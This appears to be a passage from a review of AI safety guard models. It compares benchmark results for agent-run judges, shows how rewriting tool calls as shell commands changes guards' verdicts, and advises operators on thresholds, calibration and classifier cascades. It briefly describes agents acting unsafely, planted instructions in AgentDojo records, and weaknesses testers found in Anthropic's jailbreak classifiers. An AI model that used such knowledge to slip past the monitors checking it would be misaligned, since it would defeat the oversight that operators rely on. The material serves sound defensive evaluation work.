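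GPT-5.2's accuracy is 90.8% on R-Judge and 69.0% here. AgentDoG-4B's falls from 91.8% to 64.0%, which takes it from 1 point ahead of GPT-5.2 to 5 points behind. In the table below, the share of safe runs flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 18% | 76.4% | 74.9 |
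| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 74% | 23% | 75.5% | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 73.7% | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 41% | 69.0% | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 70% | 37% | 66.8% | 67.8 |
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | 89% | 61% | 64.0% | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, its base model | 15% | 4% | 55.7% | 25.5 |
| A judge that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 49.7% | 66.4 |

AgentDoG has almost the same F1 as GPT-5.2, but that score hides its high rate of false alarms. It flags three out of five safe runs, compared with about one in ten on the first version of ATBench. Its detection of unsafe runs has fallen much less, from 96% to 89%. The small model lost its lead mainly because it now flags far more safe runs, and an agent it supervised would have most of its legitimate work questioned.

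Delayed triggers don't explain the results well, since AgentDoG scores 98% and GPT-5.4 scores 96% on the runs that test them. Li and colleagues don't give the mix of safe and unsafe runs in this group, but it must be almost entirely unsafe, because Qwen3Guard calls nearly every run safe and scores 0%. The scores therefore measure only how many unsafe runs a model catches, which favours a guard that flags a lot. Every published score for the group is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 runs, so AgentDoG's lead over GPT-5.4 may be a single run.

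More likely, AgentDoG is quicker to flag material that differs from its training data. It also flagged most of the safe actions in the StepGuard comparison described earlier. R-Judge dates from 2024, so training-data contamination may also have made that test easier.

### What the test counts as unsafe

GPT-5.2's decline may be partly due to a change in how ATBench's runs were labelled. For the first version, four general models voted on each run's label, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro were two of the four, so their votes helped determine the labels they were later scored against. For the new version, each label came from the plan behind the run. A language model checked the label, and five of the researchers then audited all 1,000 runs, changing only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts.

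The researchers knew the intended label during the audit, so it doesn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree with that label. Some cases are debatable. In the support group example, the user had told the agent to remove the member and unassign all active tickets immediately. Li and colleagues label the run unsafe because the agent did not ask for confirmation, but a reasonable judge could say that the agent did as it was told.

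The general models also had to guess what counted as unsafe, because their prompt defined an unsafe run only as one in which "the agent takes unsafe actions". ATBench counts wasting money on needless work as unsafe, which AgentDoG could learn from its training data but GPT-5.4 could not learn from the prompt. The models also had to reply with one word, although reasoning made a large difference to some general models in the policy tests. A fuller prompt would probably raise the general models' scores, so the gap between them and AgentDoG could be larger than the table shows.

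### Naming what went wrong

AgentDoG still leads at diagnosing unsafe runs. The table shows how often each model picked the right label on the two versions of ATBench.

| Model and test | Source of risk | Agent's failure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4 billion), first version | 82.0% | 32.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, first version | 41.6% | 20.4% | 30.8% |
| AgentDoG (4 billion), new version | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
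| GPT-5.4, new version | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| People, sample of 50 runs from the new version | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |

The general models had the list of labels in their prompt, but AgentDoG had been trained on thousands of runs labelled with it. Training Qwen3.5-4B on only 2,000 runs raised its accuracy at identifying the source of risk from 6.6% to 32.2%, almost as high as GPT-5.4's. AgentDoG's lead is therefore better evidence of familiarity with this taxonomy than of understanding agents.

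All the models did poorly when the tool was malicious. AgentDoG identified a malicious tool as the source of the risk in 24% of such cases, and the three other models that Li and colleagues examined in detail hardly ever did. When the agent's mistake was choosing a malicious tool, AgentDoG identified that mistake 5.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and 22.2% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

AgentDoG's developers also use the model to find the step that led to a bad action. They measure how much each step raises the probability of that action:

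influence of a step = log p(action | all steps up to and including it) − log p(action | earlier steps only)

In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, and the contact list has three people with that name. The agent assumes that the user means a colleague and pays him. AgentDoG ranks this assumption among the three most influential steps, while its base model ranks the message confirming the payment there instead. But the probabilities come from AgentDoG, not from the agent that made the mistake, so the method shows which steps raise the probability that AgentDoG assigns to the payment. A single comparison with the base model also isn't enough to show that safety training improves such explanations.

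### Smaller and newer guards

The Shanghai group's next version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026), needed far less training data. The developers estimated how much each example influenced the model and kept only about 1,000 informative ones. They also extended ATBench to runs from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and from OpenClaw, another agent system. They conclude that AgentDoG 1.5 beats existing guard models on whole runs, which is a narrower claim than beating large general models. They have also used it to select safe training data for agents, provide a reward for reinforcement learning and monitor OpenClaw agents as they work.

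Pham, Vu and colleagues' *UNIGUARD* (October 2026) presents a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. They started from the smallest Qwen3Guard to try to fix chat guards' weakness at judging agent runs. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each in several forms, including a conversation, an agent's run and a run with several agents. The training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct verdicts, and the second pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different forms. The third penalises the model when its confidence on one form doesn't match how reliably it judges the others, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence.

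Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks built by others: ATBench, DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench, which pairs an agent's run with a written policy. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard (0.6 billion) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion), its base model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
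| PolicyGuard (4 billion) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard (4 billion) | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is exactly what a judge would get by flagging all 1,000 runs. UniGuard appears to tie with GPT-5.2 on this benchmark, and Pham and colleagues call it competitive with much larger models. But they report neither precision nor recall for ATBench, so the score doesn't show whether UniGuard separates safe runs from unsafe ones. The same problem affects the finding that size hardly matters, because the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters score 67.1 and 66.8, barely above 66.4.

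GPT-5.2 also scores about five points lower here than when Li and colleagues tested it, and they had already reported a score of 76.7 for GPT-5.4. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard scores 17 points below GPT-5.2.

UniGuard's better result is that its confidence tracks its accuracy more closely than AgentDoG's does. Its expected calibration error on ATBench, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is 8 points, compared with 34 for AgentDoG. When Pham and colleagues let UniGuard abstain on the runs where its confidence was lowest, it still judged 73% of all runs and its F1 rose to 75.0. Without the confidence training, it judged only 34% under the same rule. A small guard with reliable confidence could be useful even if it can't match a larger model, because it could hand its low-confidence cases to that model.

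The table also shows that results depend heavily on who built the test. AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard are each the best specialised guard on their own makers' benchmark. Of the three, only PolicyGuard clearly beats GPT-5.2 on a test with meaningful scores, and it catches almost nothing on ATBench. None of the tests here comes from UniGuard's makers, but its training data is closer to ATBench than "unseen" suggests. The 14 kinds of failure in the agent runs it was trained on correspond one for one to ATBench's 14.

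### The same call, written differently

If guards learn the format of their training data, a change of format alone could make them less accurate. An earlier benchmark, TraceSafe (Chen and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes TraceSafe as evaluating existing guards on complete records of tool calls, including risks that emerge over several steps. Guards' accuracy correlated more strongly with skill at handling structured data than with resistance to jailbreaks, but TraceSafe did not test whether changing the format alone would change their accuracy.

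*TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) took steps from the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench, where each tool call is a name with a list of arguments in JSON, a standard data format. A program rewrote every call as a line of Python and as a shell command, a type of text command that coding agents often use. The Acme payment could become "charge-token --amount 150" followed by the recipient's ID. The program then translated each version back to confirm that only the form had changed. The request, the history and the correct verdict stayed the same.

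The table shows eight of the guards tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of a guard's accuracy on safe calls and its accuracy on unsafe calls. Each figure in the shell column is the original rate plus the published change.

| Guard | Balanced accuracy, AgentDojo | Balanced accuracy, AgentHarm | Safe AgentDojo calls flagged, original | Same calls as shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.3 | 83.1 | 1% | 1% |
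| StepGuard (4 billion) | 97.8 | 75.4 | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 80.7 | 8% | 11% |
| TS-Guard (7.6 billion) | 90.3 | 75.2 | 8% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion) | 82.4 | 74.2 | 35% | 34% |
| ShieldAgent (7 billion) | 75.9 | 58.5 | 40% | 66% |
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | 68.7 | 51.9 | 63% | 92% |
| Safiron (8 billion) | 57.4 | 51.0 | 16% | 63% |

Four of the five specialised guards flag far more safe calls when the calls are written as shell commands, while the general models hardly change. TS-Guard's false-positive rate rises even more, by 38 points, on Agent Security Bench, which supplied most of its training data. Python versions of the calls cause smaller shifts, so the unfamiliar syntax seems to matter more than the extra wrapper around the call.

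The comparison puts AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron at a disadvantage because they judge whole runs or plans, and the researchers had to adapt the steps to fit them. Their low starting scores therefore don't measure how well they do the task they were built for, though the change in scores from one format to the other is still informative. The researchers cite the AgentDoG 1.5 paper for the AgentDoG model in the table, so training on fewer, better examples may not have fixed its false alarms.

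StepGuard is the exception and has the best result for small models in this section. Outside researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter model against general models from 2026. On AgentDojo, it came within half a point of Gemini 3.8 Flash and beat Claude Sonnet 5. It also beat Qwen 3.8, a general model nearly seven times its size that operators could run on their own machines. On AgentHarm, where the user's request is malicious, StepGuard was 8 points behind Gemini and 5 behind Claude. One reservation is that the steps and their labels come from TS-Bench, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger attribute StepGuard and TS-Guard to the same group.

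StepGuard's training on paired safe and unsafe runs could explain why the format doesn't impair its judgments. The researchers say that five specialised guards are too few to identify the property responsible for the difference.

In another experiment, they hid the user's request from Gemini, and its balanced accuracy on AgentDojo stayed at 98.3. The sign of danger in AgentDojo is an instruction planted earlier in the record, which a judge can spot without knowing what the user wanted. In the Acme payment, however, a judge cannot tell that the payee is wrong without reading the request. A near-perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore little evidence that a guard, small or large, would have caught that error.

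A guard's verdicts also depend on how the agent explains its actions. In these records, the agent writes a short thought before each call. Without those thoughts, the share of safe AgentDojo calls that AgentDoG flagged rose by 12 percentage points. The share that Claude flagged fell by 3 points, apparently because the thoughts had repeated the attacker's instruction.

An operator can undo the shell effect in this test with about forty lines of code that convert each command back to the original call before the guard reads it. This works because every test command contains exactly one call in a known style. But a coding agent can also write its own script, which may contain no simple call to recover.

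## Choosing and checking a model for a particular use

An operator can use published scores to decide which models to try. It then has to test those models itself, because a model's rank changes with the policy, the mix of messages and the way users disguise what they write.

In October 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announced a practical guide from the company Musubi and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools. The guide lists four questions about each candidate model: how accurate it is on the operator's own policy, what it costs at the operator's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes.

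These are good questions, but Musubi also makes one of the candidates. The guide marks the launch of its PolicyLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and scores several categories at once. A platform with 20 rules might therefore need far fewer checks per message than with Shieldstral, which answers one question at a time. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a smaller version that can use either a fixed list of harms or the operator's own categories. The launch announcement gives no accuracy figures, so operators would need to run PolicyLM through the same test as the other candidates.

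### Write the policy and label real messages

A policy has to specify which kinds of message are off limits, not just which subjects. The policy in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* separates requests for harmful help, messages that are harmful in themselves, and "benign mentions" of a sensitive subject in news, fiction or education. It also gives short examples, such as a harmless question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. People labelling the test messages should use the same policy text as the models. If the labellers often disagree about one kind of message, the policy probably needs another sentence about it.

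A random sample of traffic is the right way to measure false alarms, but it contains too few harmful messages to measure recall. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a sample of 2,000 has about ten harmful ones. With 200 harmful messages, the margin of error on a recall of 90% is about four percentage points. The operator therefore needs a separate collection of harmful messages. These need to come from user reports and moderators' decisions as well as the current filter, because using only what the filter caught would favour models that resemble it.

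Harmless text that resembles harmful text needs its own test group. Ponak and colleagues recall that in 1996 AOL's profanity filter kept residents of Scunthorpe from signing up because the town's name contains an obscene word. Newer models make the same kind of mistake with whole sentences. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) list some errors by their small guard model, which classed "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as a crime and a question about family gatherings as hate.

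Labellers should also see only the text that the model will receive. Some of GLiGuard's apparent misses were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", labelled "unsafe" because of a conversation that the model never received.

The newest evasive messages go into a separate set that nobody uses to adjust prompts or thresholds. Splitting by date is better than splitting at random, because a random split puts near-copies of the same trick in both sets. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a detector of hacking requests at Google DeepMind. They set its thresholds on one group of datasets and tested it on others that differed from that group. Only the test data included known jailbreaks and attacks from an automated program.

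### Give each candidate the same chance

The shortlist should include a small specialised model, a general model of similar size and a large general model. Each should get the same policy and the same number of attempts to improve its prompt. When Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it gave the safeguard versions a full policy with definitions and examples, but gave the general versions only a short instruction. Any gap between the two therefore partly reflects the prompts, and Artificial Analysis calls the general versions' results exploratory. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, tried eight other prompts for the general model they compared with their detector and found no significant improvement.

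The order of the answer options can affect a model's errors more than the wording of the instruction. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026), a benchmark of general models and guards, tested whether each model still made mostly the same kind of error, false alarms or misses, when its prompt changed. Rewording the instruction preserved the main kind of error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, but swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. An operator can run this check in an afternoon.

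A small difference between two models' results may be due to chance. Suppose model A catches 180 of 200 harmful messages and model B catches 186, with B catching ten that A misses and A catching four that B misses. Two equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. The operator could then choose between them based on false alarms or cost, or label more messages and compare them again.

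### Read speed figures with their conditions

GLiGuard shows how much a speed claim depends on what the model is compared with. It is a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, which reads the whole text at once and scores the possible labels without generating text. The labels are part of the input, so the model can judge safety, the type of harm and the type of attack in a single pass.

Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard averages an F1 of 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best guard they tested. On responses it averages 82.7, second to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 84.1. The gap between the two on responses depends heavily on SafeRLHF, one of the four test sets, where GLiGuard leads by 14 points. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 82.1 and Qwen3Guard 88.6. The researchers chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's verdicts using scores on these same test sets. They did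 not compare GLiGuard with any general models.

The table shows how many milliseconds each model took per message when it handled one message at a time. The models ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Message of 64 tokens | Message of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | 26 | 73 |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 85 | 314 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 426 | 486 |

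The claim of nearly 17 times lower latency comes from comparing GLiGuard with Qwen3Guard on the shortest messages. On the longest messages, GLiGuard is less than seven times as fast as Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma is the largest model in the table, but it is much faster than Qwen3Guard because it answers with a single word. GLiGuard is only three to four times as fast as ShieldGemma.

The larger guards might also run faster on software built for serving many users, since Zaratiana and colleagues ran them with a standard Hugging Face function. Their figures for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard look odd. Its throughput stays at about 2.3 messages per second whether it receives one message at a time or 16, while the 8-billion-parameter version's rises from 2.5 to 19.

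In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a different family of small encoders, which they also call "GLiGuard" for short. The fastest takes 0.019 seconds per request on an A100. It is 39 times as fast as the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard (0.744 seconds), but less than three times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard (0.051 seconds). The two larger models are both guards of about the same size, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either ratio.

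Artificial Analysis timed guards on newer B200-class GPUs with model-serving software. After 20 warm-up requests, it sent 450 prompts one at a time and measured the time to a complete answer. These times are a good guide to how long one user waits on an idle machine, but they are of little use for predicting waits on a busy one. OpenAI's moderation service ran on OpenAI's own servers, so its times aren't directly comparable with the rest. Artificial Analysis partnered with Nvidia, which has several guards in the comparison, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

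The operator should compare these speeds with its own load. A million messages a day averages about 12 per second. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests, one A100 GPU processed 14 messages per second in batches of eight with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and 203 with GLiGuard. Qwen3Guard could barely handle the average load on one GPU and would need more GPUs at peak hours.

### Work out what happens when harm is rare

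Suppose 0.5% of the million messages are harmful, and a model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The model catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful messages and misses 500. It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Only about 18% of its 24,400 flags are correct.

On an evenly split test set, about 98% of the same model's flags would be right.

Whether the model is worth using depends on the cost of each error. It stops 4,500 harmful messages at the price of 19,900 false alarms, so blocking automatically makes sense only if a missed harmful message is at least 4.4 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. Hu puts the same trade-off into a formula:

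cost per message = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × w × miss rate

Here p is the share of messages that are harmful, and w is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With p at 1% and w at 1, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of Hu's six general models, at about 0.10. A model that flagged nothing would have a weighted error of only 0.01. The operator should always include using no model among the options, since even the model with the lowest weighted error can be worse than none.

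### Set the threshold, and check what the scores mean

Many models return a score that looks like a probability. If it is one, the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of w, flagging a message that has probability q of being harmful has an expected loss of 1 − q, and letting it through has an expected loss of q × w. The operator should therefore flag it when q is above 1 ÷ (1 + w). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

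Hu found that general models were far too sure of themselves, with an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 74%. Temperature scaling reduces this calibration error with a single number, T, fitted on labelled examples:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z ÷ T)), where z = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The best temperature (T) for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a score of 99% into about 62%. Across the six general models, using a separate temperature for each cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

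Scaling doesn't change any verdict at a 50% threshold, because every score stays on the same side of it. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items before scaling and would still flag them afterwards. Scaling becomes useful when the operator moves the threshold to reflect how much worse one kind of error is than the other, as in the 9% example.

Scaling also does not change the order of the confidence scores, and that order determines how useful human review will be. When Hu sent the least confident half of the items to a reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, because many of that model's errors were among its most confident verdicts.

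Operators can easily misapply a temperature fitted on a public benchmark. Half of Hu's items are harmful, so the scaled scores are right for that mix. On a service where 0.5% of messages are harmful, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 4%, if nothing else differs. The operator can correct for this by multiplying the odds, here 9 to 1, by 0.005 ÷ 0.995, but it is safer to also check the result on a random sample of the service's own messages.

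### Let a second model review the flags

An operator can combine a small and a large model in a cascade, where the small model screens every message and passes the ones it flags to the large model. The next table works through the million messages with invented but plausible numbers. The unit of cost is one check by the small model, and a check by the large model costs 50 units. The large model confirms the flag on 95% of the harmful messages it reviews and 5% of the harmless ones. When it checks all traffic, its false positive rate is 1%, because most messages are easier to classify than the flagged ones.

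| Arrangement | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 1.0 million |
| Small, then large | 4,275 | 995 | 81% | 2.2 million |
| Small with a lower threshold, then large | 4,655 | 3,980 | 54% | 5.2 million |
| Large model alone | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% | 50 million |

Using the large model to review only the 24,400 flags removes 95% of the false alarms and costs less than a twentieth as much as running it on everything. If people then check each remaining flag for 30 seconds, they need about 44 hours, compared with 203 hours to check all the original flags.

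The cascade still misses the 500 harmful messages that the small model let through, and the large model wrongly clears another 225 that the small one had caught. The operator can offset these misses by lowering the small model's threshold, since a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check. In the third row, the small model has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 8%, and the cascade catches more harmful messages than the small model did alone at its original threshold.

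The savings shrink if the two models make the same mistakes, which is a real risk when the small model was trained on the large model's labels. A cascade may also be pointless on a small forum, where sending every post to the large model costs little.

Anthropic uses a cascade of classifiers to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked everything, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced this system with a small classifier that passed about 10% of traffic to one roughly three times its size. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost because it read everything. Making it cheaper to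 run would therefore save more than sending less traffic to the larger classifier.

The production version has such a check, called a linear probe. It applies a simple formula to the internal states that Claude already computes while answering, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both scores. The system needs 3.5% of the computation used by Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design. In a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, including correct refusals.

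The savings are better established than the gain in security. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, they would expect to find about four in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also covered only weapons. The design suits only operators who can read the model's internal states, which excludes anyone who rents a model through a paid service.

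Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe allows messages with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted general model. Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of messages to Gemini gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide margins of error. A version costing about one-fiftieth as much as Gemini alone also outperformed it. This design can catch some harmful messages that the probe would have narrowly allowed, but the probe's most confident mistakes get no second check. The researchers also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

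### Keep testing after launch

An operator should rerun the test when it edits the policy, when a supplier changes a model, and when moderators notice a new disguise. Once the operator has used the held-back messages to change a prompt or threshold, they no longer show how the system handles something new. The operator can move them to the regular test set and should hold back newer messages to replace them.

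Flags are easy to check because moderators already look at them, but misses are much harder to find. In the example with the small model alone, the 975,600 messages it let through include 500 harmful ones, or about one in 1,950, so a moderator who read 2,000 of the passed messages at random would find about one. Checking user reports and messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. The operator can also run the large model on a random 1% of the messages that passed. That would take about 490,000 units on the table's scale, and the sample would contain about five misses a day, some of them in disguises that nobody had reported.
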